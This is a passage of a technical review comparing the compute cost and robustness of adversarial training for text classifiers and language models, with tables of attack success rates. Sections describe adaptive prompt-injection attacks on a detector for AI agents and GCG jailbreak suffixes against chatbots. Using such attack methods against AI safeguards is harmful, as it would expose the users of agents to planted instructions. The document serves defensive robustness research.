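| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| PGD noise in the embeddings | 92.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
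| TextFooler | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad, five steps | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

Training on the short search raised accuracy under the long one from 6.0% to 50.6%, which is good evidence that training on a much weaker version of an attack can protect a model against the stronger version. It also raised accuracy under the other three attacks by 15 to 29 points. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy by 34 points under TextFooler itself but by only 7 to 10 points under the other attacks.

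The model trained with TextGrad made nearly three times as many mistakes on unaltered sentences as the ordinary model, so it would be a poor choice where attacks are rare.

### Changed words and changed characters

Protection transfers less well between word and character attacks. In the Charmer paper, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with either Charmer's character changes or TextGrad's token changes, then attacked each model with TextFooler and with Charmer limited to one character change. The figures after ± show the spread over five training runs.

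| Training | Clean accuracy | Charmer's success rate | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Charmer | 87.20% ± 1.34 | 20.34% ± 1.17 | 95.17% ± 1.15 |
| TextGrad | 80.94% ± 0.60 | 67.34% ± 4.87 | 71.36% ± 3.63 |

Training on character changes gave no protection against word changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training on word changes makes a model more vulnerable to character changes, but the rise of 3.3 points is smaller than the spread between runs. Their results still suggest that TextGrad training gives no protection against character changes.

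The loss of clean accuracy is a clearer harm. If the success rates count only sentences that the model classified correctly, accuracy under Charmer is 33% after ordinary training and 26% after TextGrad training. More than half of that drop comes from extra mistakes on unaltered text.

The lack of transfer may be due to how BERT splits words into tokens. A synonym usually produces familiar tokens with somewhat different vectors, while a misspelling can cause BERT to split a familiar word into several unrelated fragments. Training on either kind of change therefore gives the model little exposure to the other.

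Even among character changes, the result depends heavily on which ones the test allows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack a 2020 defence that converts words to more robust encodings before BERT classifies the text. Charmer succeeded 0.96% of the time under the restrictions the defence's developers had used, such as leaving a word's first and last letters unchanged. It succeeded 98.09% of the time when the researchers dropped only the rule that restricted changes to lower-case English letters.

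### When the attacker uses other synonyms

In their benchmark of eleven defences for BERT, Li and colleagues gave attackers and defenders different synonym lists, because a developer can't control which list an attacker uses. The attackers' synonyms came from counter-fitted embeddings, and the defenders' came from ordinary GloVe embeddings.

The lists still overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Protection depends more on the share of the attackers' synonyms that the defenders trained on, which could be lower.

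Li and colleagues also tested three of the defences with the attackers' own list. ASCC and DNE train on mixtures of synonym embeddings. SAFER makes many randomly altered copies of a text and averages the classifier's scores for them. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, which was 19.1% for the ordinary model.

| Defence | Same synonyms as the attacker | Different synonyms | Share of the gain lost |
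|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 54% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 63% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 54% |

More than half of the improvement over the ordinary model disappeared in each case. This is a reason to discount results from tests in which the attack and the defence use the same synonym list, including the high accuracy of ATFL, which trains on FGPM's synonym substitutions.

The next table compares several defences under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, where attackers and defenders use different lists. Adversarial data augmentation generates adversarial examples once, before training. RanMASK hides words at random and averages the results, so it needs no synonyms. FreeLB++ is FreeLB with larger noise.

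| Defence | AG's News: TextFooler / BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler / BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% / 27.2% | 10.3% / 5.8% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 38.6% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 7.4% |
| PGD noise | 24.8% / 39.4% | 26.0% / 21.0% |
| ASCC | 28.2% / 32.7% | 19.4% / 11.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% / 39.3% | 39.5% / 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% / 49.5% | 22.0% / 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% / 41.8% | 45.3% / 39.9% |

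Training on pre-generated examples worked well for short news items but poorly for long reviews, as in Ivgi and Berant's experiments. Li and colleagues point out that this method also requires knowing the attack in advance. FreeLB++ did best in three of the four columns without a synonym list, but it isn't fast. It took 30 gradient steps on AG's News and ten on IMDB.

Its advantage may come more from the size of the noise than from the number of search steps. In a separate test with PGD, increasing the limit on the noise from 0.01 to 0.1 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 43.6%. This fits FAT's results, in which a single step with enough noise worked about as well as several steps.

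Some defences also score well because they make the attack's search harder. When SAFER chose the label by a vote across its altered copies instead of averaging their scores, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so changing a word usually leaves the output the same and gives TextFooler no information about which substitutions are bringing it closer to success. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores when comparing defences.

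### Catastrophic overfitting

Image classifiers trained on a one-step attack can specialise in it so heavily that their accuracy under PGD collapses, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the problem as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training data.

In its example on CIFAR-10, the collapse came at about the 13th epoch. Accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly fell, while accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images. Someone who monitored only FGSM, the training attack, would have thought the model was improving.

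*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an early sign of the collapse. For a few images, the attack's step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the original image, 2.0 halfway along the step and 0.3 at the end. FGSM takes the whole step at once and produces an easy example, while PGD takes smaller steps and can find the peak. The paper reports that penalizing these abnormal examples prevents the collapse with almost no extra computation.

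Other remedies change the attack. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) adds stronger random noise before the gradient step and doesn't clip the result back to the usual range. It reports that this prevents the collapse even for large disturbances, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that the collapse still occurs when they are large enough. According to *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), multi-step examples can also prevent the collapse, although they reduce the time saved.

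The cause of the collapse is still unclear. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately by adding features to natural images. These features help with ordinary classification but are not enough for robust classification.

These findings concern images, and the evidence for text is indirect. Accuracy under TextFooler was much higher after 30 epochs of FAT than after ten, whereas a similar collapse caused by FAT's one-step noise might have lowered it late in training. But FAT's noise is small, and image classifiers are more likely to collapse when disturbances are large. The TextFooler results also can't rule out a collapse under multi-step noise, which is the test that reveals the problem in images.

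Training on real altered texts could fail in a similar way if the model learned to make the gradient point towards harmless substitutions. The ATFL results are evidence against this, because the trained models did as well under attacks that use no gradients as under FGPM. The HotFlip news classifier also kept some robustness when a beam search replaced the one-step attack used in training.

However, a model can resist one gradient attack without being robust. Hou and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained with ASCC on SST-2. The gradient attack GBDA succeeded only 27.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% against an ordinary model. But against the same ASCC model, TextGrad succeeded 92.0% of the time and the query-based attack BBA 91.7%. ASCC training had made GBDA worse at finding adversarial examples without removing most of them. This resembles catastrophic overfitting, but the results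 don't show whether robustness collapsed suddenly during training.

### Altered texts with the wrong label

All these comparisons assume that an altered text keeps its correct label. When TextFooler changes "compelling" to "unconvincing" in a positive review, the training procedure still labels the result positive. The model then learns that "unconvincing" is praise, which can make it less accurate on ordinary reviews. This probably explains why training with A2T-MLM lowered BERT's clean accuracy, for example from 90.29% to 87.87% on SNLI.

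Wrong labels can also make the better of two models look worse. If a substitution actually turns a positive review into a negative one, a model counts as fooled if it correctly predicts negative and as robust if it still predicts positive. Yoo and Qi suspect that this is why A2T-MLM succeeded against RoBERTa on 81.5% of IMDB reviews but against BERT on only 76.6%, although RoBERTa is more accurate on clean text.

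Suppose an attack can reverse the reviewer's verdict in 30 of 100 reviews while the labels stay the same. A perfect classifier would then have at most 70% accuracy under a thorough version of that attack. A model trained on these mislabelled texts might score higher by learning to ignore the words that carry the verdict. High accuracy under a loosely filtered attack can therefore be a bad sign, especially when clean accuracy has fallen.

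How often this happens is less clear. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a figure of 56.5% for TextGrad, but Hou and colleagues don't give that figure in the summary of their human evaluation. They report there only that TextGrad did better than BAE, and leave the details to an appendix.

Even if the figure is right, it does not apply to attacks with strict synonym filters, because TextGrad takes its substitutes from a language model and may change a quarter of the tokens. A substitution can also change a text's meaning without changing its label, as in the news item where the Senate vote moved to Thursday.

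Abad Rocamora and colleagues also cite Morris and colleagues (2020) to show that word-level attacks often fail to preserve meaning despite their similarity filters. Yoo and Qi attribute their attacks' fairly low success rates to the strict limits they used, which Morris and colleagues recommend. A low success rate can therefore result from strict limits meant to preserve meaning rather than from a poor search.

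### Noise and paraphrases in a detector of malicious instructions

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (August 2026) tests two training methods that need little compute against a much stronger attack. Its classifier is designed for AI agents, programs that read web pages or emails and act on a user's behalf. The classifier removes sentences that look like instructions planted by an attacker. The tests used an adaptive attacker that repeatedly rephrased its instructions in response to failures.

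One version of the training added one-step noise to a sentence's numerical features and recomputed the noise for every batch. The other used paraphrases that a language model had written once, in advance, without testing them on the classifier. The table shows results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Each cell gives the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack, then the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

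| Share of adversarial data | Noise | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% / 8.0% | 57.6% / 8.0% |
| 0.5% | 57.7% / 6.6% | 57.1% / 6.6% |
| 1% | 49.4% / 4.2% | 50.5% / 3.8% |
| 5% | 44.0% / 2.1% | 41.7% / 0.0% |
| 10% | 44.0% / 1.9% | 24.6% / 0.0% |

The two methods offered nearly the same trade-off between completed tasks and successful attacks, though paraphrases usually kept the agent slightly more useful. Both protected against an attack that neither had used in training. But most of the protection came from the classifier itself. Without any defence, 52.5% of the attacks succeeded, and a classifier with ordinary training reduced this to 8.0%.

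Noise worked well in this method, but FAT gave little protection against rephrased sentences. FAT adds noise to the vectors of individual words, while this method adds it to features that represent whole sentences. Paraphrases are probably closer together in those features, so small amounts of noise may imitate them better.

Two design choices may explain why paraphrases written in advance worked so well, despite the evidence for generating fresh examples. The study requested 21 paraphrases of each instruction in seven styles, which provided a lot of variety. It also trained only a small classifier and kept the large text encoder fixed, so the paraphrases' features stayed the same throughout training.

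The trade-off was worse on AgentDyn, a set of longer and more complex tasks. Training with 1% adversarial data lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 8.6% to 6.9% with noise and 6.5% with paraphrases, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks from 36.7% to 24.7% and 26.1%, respectively. The 36.7% may be partly luck, because making the ordinary classifier more lenient should preserve more useful sentences, yet it lowered the share to 23.3%. Results also varied by application. Adversarial training blocked many more attacks on banking and Slack tasks with little or no loss of usefulness, but on GitHub tasks it made the agent considerably less useful for only a modest gain in security.

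## How much longer than ordinary training does it still take?

An epoch of adversarial training can include three kinds of work: training on the original texts, training on the altered ones, and running the attack. If the unit of cost is one ordinary training update on one text (a forward and a backward pass), the overhead ratio is

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{adv}}}{E_{\text{ord}}}\,(u+a+s\,c)$$

Here u is the number of original texts the model trains on in an epoch, and a is the number of adversarial examples, both divided by the size of the training set. The attack tries to alter a share s of the training set, and each attempt takes c units of time. Adversarial training takes E_adv epochs, and ordinary training takes E_ord.

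As before, a query counts as a third of a unit. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ratio to estimate training compute for much larger classifiers. Strictly, c should also include the time an attack spends outside the classifier, but the pass counts in the next table leave it out.

| Training | u | a | s | c | Ratio per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
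| One gradient per text, altered texts only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One gradient per text, originals as well | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| PGD, ten steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| TextFooler, 1,533 queries per text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 511 | 513 |
| TextFooler on a fifth of the texts | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 511 | 103 |

A method that computes a new gradient for every text needs one forward and backward pass to find the change to the text and another to train on the result, so it takes at least twice as long as ordinary training. Training on the original texts as well raises this to three times as long, the figure Ebrahimi and colleagues gave for translation.

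In principle, training can skip the third pass, because the backward pass used to update the model on the original text can also supply the gradient for the attack, much as in the "free" method for images. This works only if the attack starts from the unaltered text, so it would not work for FAT, for example, which starts from text with noise already added.

Attacking fewer texts saves a lot of time only when the attack is slow. With TextFooler, attacking a fifth of the texts reduces training time from 513 times that of ordinary training to 103 times. With a one-gradient attack, training time falls from 3 times that of ordinary training to 1.4 times.

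### An epoch of A2T on film reviews

Yoo and Qi give no training times for A2T, but one can estimate them from the speed of the attack, about six seconds per review. The time it takes to collect the target of 4,000 adversarial examples from the 20,000 training reviews depends on how often the attack succeeds:

| Success rate | Attacks | Adversarial examples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 6.7 |
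| 42.9%, as against the ordinary BERT | 9,324 | 4,000 | 15.5 |
| 12.7%, as against BERT after A2T training | 20,000 | 2,540 | 33.3 |

The table follows Yoo and Qi's description, in which the program skips failed attacks and tries other reviews instead. Their printed algorithm counts every attack towards the target, including failed ones, so it would stop after 4,000 attacks and take 6.7 hours in every epoch. It is probably a simplification, because a failed attack returns no text to add to the training data.

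Yang and colleagues' PGD timing suggests that an ordinary epoch takes about 11 minutes for 25,000 reviews, or 8.7 minutes for 20,000. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) measured an ordinary epoch directly, on a different graphics card, at 17.7 minutes, or 14.1 minutes when scaled to 20,000 reviews. Finding 4,000 examples at a success rate of 42.9% would therefore take 66 to 107 times as long as an ordinary epoch, and attacking all 20,000 reviews would take 141 to 229 times as long.

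A2T training consists of one ordinary epoch and three adversarial ones. If the attack success rate were 42.9% in the first adversarial epoch and 12.7% in the other two, the attacks would take 82 hours, and the whole training would take 88 to 142 times as long as four ordinary epochs. With the printed algorithm, the attacks would take 20 hours, and the whole training would take 22 to 35 times as long.

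These estimates combine timings from different hardware and assume the attack succeeds as often on training reviews as on test reviews. They may also overstate the training time, because Yoo and Qi don't say whether they timed the attack with the 200-query limit used in training or the 2,000-query limit used in testing. In a 200-word review, A2T can replace 20 words and tries at most 20 substitutes for each, so a failed attack uses up to about 400 queries under the higher limit and 200 under the lower one. Running the attack on several graphics processors, as Yoo and Qi suggest, shortens the training time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

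### Robust models take longer to attack

The estimate uses six seconds for every attack, so it leaves out the slowdown as training makes the model harder to fool. Yang and colleagues report that, for BERT on IMDB, TextFooler averaged 1,533 queries per review against the ordinary model and 2,574 against the model trained with FAT, or 68% more. They took the first figure from Liu and colleagues and measured the second themselves, so small differences in set-up may have contributed to the increase. On DBPedia, where they ran both tests, the average rose by a similar proportion, from 444 to 720.

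The increase is much larger per adversarial example. TextFooler succeeded on 74% of the reviews that the ordinary model classified correctly, but on only about 25% of those that the FAT model did. Dividing the queries by these rates gives about 2,070 queries per adversarial example for the ordinary model and 10,100 for the FAT model. A training method that discards failed attacks would therefore need almost five times as many queries to collect the same number of examples against the FAT model.

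However, more robust models don't always take more queries to attack. In the same comparison, the PGD-trained model had slightly higher accuracy under TextFooler than the ordinary model (26.3% against 24.5%), but the attack averaged only 1,194 queries.

### Measured times for BERT

Liu and colleagues timed one epoch of training with six methods on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, using the same batch size for every method on a given dataset. Four of the methods, PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, add noise inside the model, and each took five attack steps. TAVAT keeps a record of past noise for each token and starts from it, while InfoBERT adds terms to the loss that favour stable features of the text. The table gives seconds per epoch, with the overhead ratio in brackets.

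| Training | SST-2 | QNLI | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 260 | 1,193 | 1,059 |
| Flooding | 272 (1.05) | 1,222 (1.02) | 1,087 (1.03) |
| TAVAT | 967 (3.7) | 4,105 (3.4) | 4,609 (4.4) |
| FreeLB | 1,041 (4.0) | 4,340 (3.6) | 4,457 (4.2) |
| PGD | 1,305 (5.0) | 5,571 (4.7) | 5,664 (5.3) |
| InfoBERT | 2,174 (8.4) | 12,077 (10.1) | 19,279 (18.2) |

Counting passes gives expected ratios of 6 for five-step PGD and 5 for FreeLB, each about one higher than the measured ratio. A likely reason is that some work, such as loading the data and updating the parameters, happens once per batch regardless of the number of attack steps. If that work takes a fifth of an ordinary epoch, the expected ratios fall to 5.0 and 4.2, close to the measurements. The same correction would raise the ordinary epoch time inferred from Yang and colleagues' PGD timing from 11 minutes to about 13.

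### Training without an attack

Flooding takes almost no extra time because it doesn't generate adversarial examples. It only changes the loss J that training minimises:

$$\tilde J(\theta)=|J(\theta)-b|+b$$

The constant b is the flood level. If b is 0.1, a batch with a loss of 0.3 still counts as 0.3, and training lowers the loss as usual. A batch with a loss of 0.04 counts as 0.16, and training can reduce that number only by raising the real loss. The loss therefore stays near 0.1 instead of falling to zero.

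The method comes from earlier work on overfitting, and Liu and colleagues explain why it might also help against attacks. Near the flood level, training alternates between steps that lower the loss and steps that raise it. Two such steps almost cancel out, leaving approximately

$$\theta_{n+1}\approx\theta_{n-1}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla_\theta\|g\|^2$$

where ε is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The small remaining step makes this gradient shorter, so the model moves to a region where the loss changes little when its parameters change. That isn't the same as a loss that changes little when the words change. The link between the two rests on experiments, not on this derivation.

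Flooding-X adds a way to choose b. It compares the gradients of different batches to find when an update that lowers the loss on one batch begins to raise it on others, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of overfitting. They then look for b near the training loss at that point. The next table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler after ten epochs. MRPC is a small set of sentence pairs.

| Training | IMDB | AG's News | SST-2 | QNLI | MRPC |
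|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.5% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| PGD, five steps | 26.3% | 37.2% | 16.6% | 28.1% | 6.9% |
| Flooding | 39.5% | 38.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| Flooding-X | 40.5% | 42.4% | 34.9% | 27.9% | 19.9% |

Flooding-X did better than five-step PGD on four datasets and almost as well on QNLI, and each epoch took about a fifth as long. Part of this lead may be due to short training, since PGD becomes much more robust after the tenth epoch.

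The ratio of 1.02 to 1.05 also leaves out the search for b. Liu and colleagues tried values for plain flooding in steps of 0.01 and found that small changes had a large effect on robustness. Each value requires its own training run, so trying ten would raise the ratio to about 10. Flooding-X narrows the range, but the timings don't show how long it takes to compare gradients or how many training runs are still needed.

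Yang and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Flooding-X. On DBPedia, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 28.6% with Flooding-X, compared with 19.0% after ordinary training and 66.5% with PGD. For RoBERTa on IMDB, Flooding-X reached 44.8% and PGD 49.4%. Flooding-X also held up against GBDA, a white-box attack, with 40.0% accuracy on IMDB compared with 0.4% for the ordinary model, so its robustness there doesn't seem to come only from disrupting attacks that rely on queries. The method is worth trying because it takes so little time, but PGD is far more effective on some datasets.

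### Overhead ratios side by side

The next table combines these ratios with those from earlier experiments. A ratio is "measured" if researchers reported a time or ratio for adversarial training alongside ordinary training of the same model, and "inferred" if it comes from pass counts or separate timings. Ratios for the attack alone exclude the time spent training on the texts.

| Training | Model and data | Ratio | Basis | What it covers |
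|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | BERT, three datasets | 1.02–1.05 | Measured | One epoch |
| FreeLB, five steps | BERT, three datasets | 3.6–4.2 | Measured | One epoch |
| PGD, five steps | BERT, three datasets | 4.7–5.3 | Measured | One epoch |
| 12 random variants, made once | BERT, IMDB | 11.5 | Measured | Whole training |
| ATFL | CNN, IMDB | 15 | Measured | One epoch |
| ATFL | Bidirectional LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 44 | Measured | One epoch |
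| TextFooler at every step | BERT, IMDB | 58.0 | Measured | Whole training |
| BFF at every step | BERT, IMDB | 270.7 | Measured | Whole training |
| FAT | BERT | 2 | Inferred | One epoch |
| FAT, 30 epochs against 10 ordinary ones | BERT | 6 | Inferred | Whole training |
| A2T, printed algorithm | BERT, IMDB | 22–35 | Inferred | Whole training |
| A2T, skipping failed attacks | BERT, IMDB | 88–142 | Inferred | Whole training |
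| A2T on every review | BERT, IMDB | 141–229 | Inferred | Attack alone, one epoch |
| TextFooler on every review | BERT, IMDB | 408–660 | Inferred | Attack alone, one epoch |

The pruning method that uses adversarial noise only at the start falls below this range, with measured ratios of 0.74 to 0.97. The table omits LEAF because there is no ordinary training time to compare its batch times with.

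The formula can also be used to estimate how long an attack takes from the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training time. Training with ATFL, TextFooler or BFF uses an original and an altered version of every text, which accounts for 2 of the ratio, and the attack accounts for the rest. An ATFL attack therefore takes about as long as 13 updates on the CNN and 42 on the LSTM. For BERT on IMDB, a TextFooler attack takes about as long as 56 updates and a BFF attack about 269.

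The table lists TextFooler twice, with a measured ratio of 58 and an inferred ratio of 408 to 660. The measured ratio comes from Ivgi and Berant, whose stored lists average only 3.6 synonyms per replaceable word. The inferred ratio uses Yoo and Qi's timing of the usual version, which has longer lists and a sentence encoder. Differences in hardware and batch size may also contribute to the gap, but the synonym list and the filters can clearly matter as much as the search method.

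### Classifiers built on large language models

Howe and colleagues turned two families of language models into classifiers by replacing their output layer. They adversarially trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, classifying film reviews and judging which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful.

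The main attack Howe and colleagues used, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. These are usually gibberish, so the text looks odd but its correct label stays the same. Like HotFlip, GCG uses the gradient to find promising tokens, but it then tests some of them with queries. At their settings, each step takes one forward and backward pass and 128 queries, which is about as much computation as 44 updates. An attack of 8 steps therefore takes as much computation as about 350 updates, and an attack of 64 steps as much as about 2,800.

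The attack probably takes much less computation in practice because only the end of the text changes. The model can store its results for everything before the added tokens and reuse them for each query. Howe and colleagues note that placing the tokens at the start requires significantly more computation because it interferes with this reuse.

They also attack very few texts. Adversarial training starts from a classifier already trained normally for three epochs on 20,000 texts. Each round then attacks 200 texts, adds the results to a pool, and trains on 1,000 texts from the pool and the original data. Recent examples and those with a high loss are more likely to be sampled. After five rounds, or 1,000 attacked texts, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

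For Pythia on the spam task, a small amount of adversarial training lowered the success rate of an attack of fixed strength from 50% to under 10%. This took 0.001% as much computation as pretraining, which covered about 300 billion tokens, so it was equivalent to training on about 3 million tokens. The three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning covered 60,000 emails in total, which is more than 3 million tokens if each input averages over 50. They probably do, because the instructions before each email already take up most of those 50 tokens. The adversarial training up to that point therefore probably took less computation than the ordinary fine-tuning, so the two together would have taken less than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning alone.

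Greater robustness takes more compute. Further rounds of training brought the attack success rate below 5% for models of every size, but Howe and colleagues lengthened the attacks from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training. They did so because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded in the later rounds. Here too, training takes more compute as the model becomes more robust, though in this case by design.

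### What a larger model gets for the extra computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds and fewer examples to become equally robust, but more computation in total, because an update on the largest Pythia model takes about 1,500 times as much computation as one on the smallest. Howe and colleagues planned for 5 rounds with the largest models, 8 with a one-billion-parameter model and 60 with the smallest, to make total computation more similar across sizes.

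The extra computation also gave some protection against attacks that inserted tokens somewhere other than the end of the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of the robustness they had gained, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the start.

Howe and colleagues also estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model of a given size. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep that success rate with less than double the computation. This advantage shrank for larger models, and they suggest that the defender may eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, although the attacker still had it at every size they tested.

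The comparison is between growth rates, so it doesn't show whether attacking takes more or less computation overall than training. A developer trains each version of a model once, while an attacker has to run the attack again for every text.

### Replacing token searches with noise

Howe and colleagues point out that noise inside the model takes less computation than GCG and might improve the defender's position. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests and compared ten steps of noise in the embeddings with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG's added tokens. R2D2 needed about 128.5 times as many forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, and 299 times as many for the whole training.

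These figures compare two kinds of adversarial training, so they don't measure how much longer either takes than ordinary fine-tuning. Ten steps of noise still take about as much compute as ten updates for each attacked request. The saving is so large because R2D2 is extremely slow, even though it saves compute by refreshing its attacks only every few training steps.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that training on noise made models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more robust to real altered text, both from GCG and from two attacks that rewrite the request. They tested on only 40 harmful requests to save computation, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The model trained with R2D2 often refused harmless requests, and the models trained on noise did so much less often. These models generate text, so the results may not carry over to classifiers.

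*MixAT* (2025) combines noise with discrete attacks, on the grounds that training on either kind alone leaves a model vulnerable to other attacks. It reports greater robustness than earlier methods across a wide range of attacks on large language models. Training on both should take longer than training on noise alone, and the extra time depends on how many texts the discrete attack alters and how long each attack takes.

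He, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed to train classifiers on noise in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They start from latent adversarial training, which adds noise to the values in one of the model's inner layers instead of to the embeddings. They estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of this method's computation. The remaining third covers one update each on the original text and the altered version. The total is therefore equivalent to about six ordinary updates, an inferred overhead ratio of 6.

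At that ratio, an attack step takes half as long as an update. This is plausible because the attack doesn't need gradients for the model's parameters and can start partway through the model.

He et al. reduce the cost in two ways. First, they run the attack on a smaller copy of the model and apply the resulting noise to the full model. The copy leaves out the quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks (the parts that process each token separately) that least affect the loss. Using this copy saves about 20% of the computation per training step. Second, they keep the original parameters fixed and train only a small added module, which has 0.0118% as many parameters as the model.

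Together, the two changes cut computation per step by an average of 29.6%, which would lower the ratio from 6 to about 4.2. The saving is small compared with the reduction in trainable parameters because each update still runs the text through the whole model and propagates gradients from the output back to the added module. He et al. report that the changes also moderately reduce robustness.
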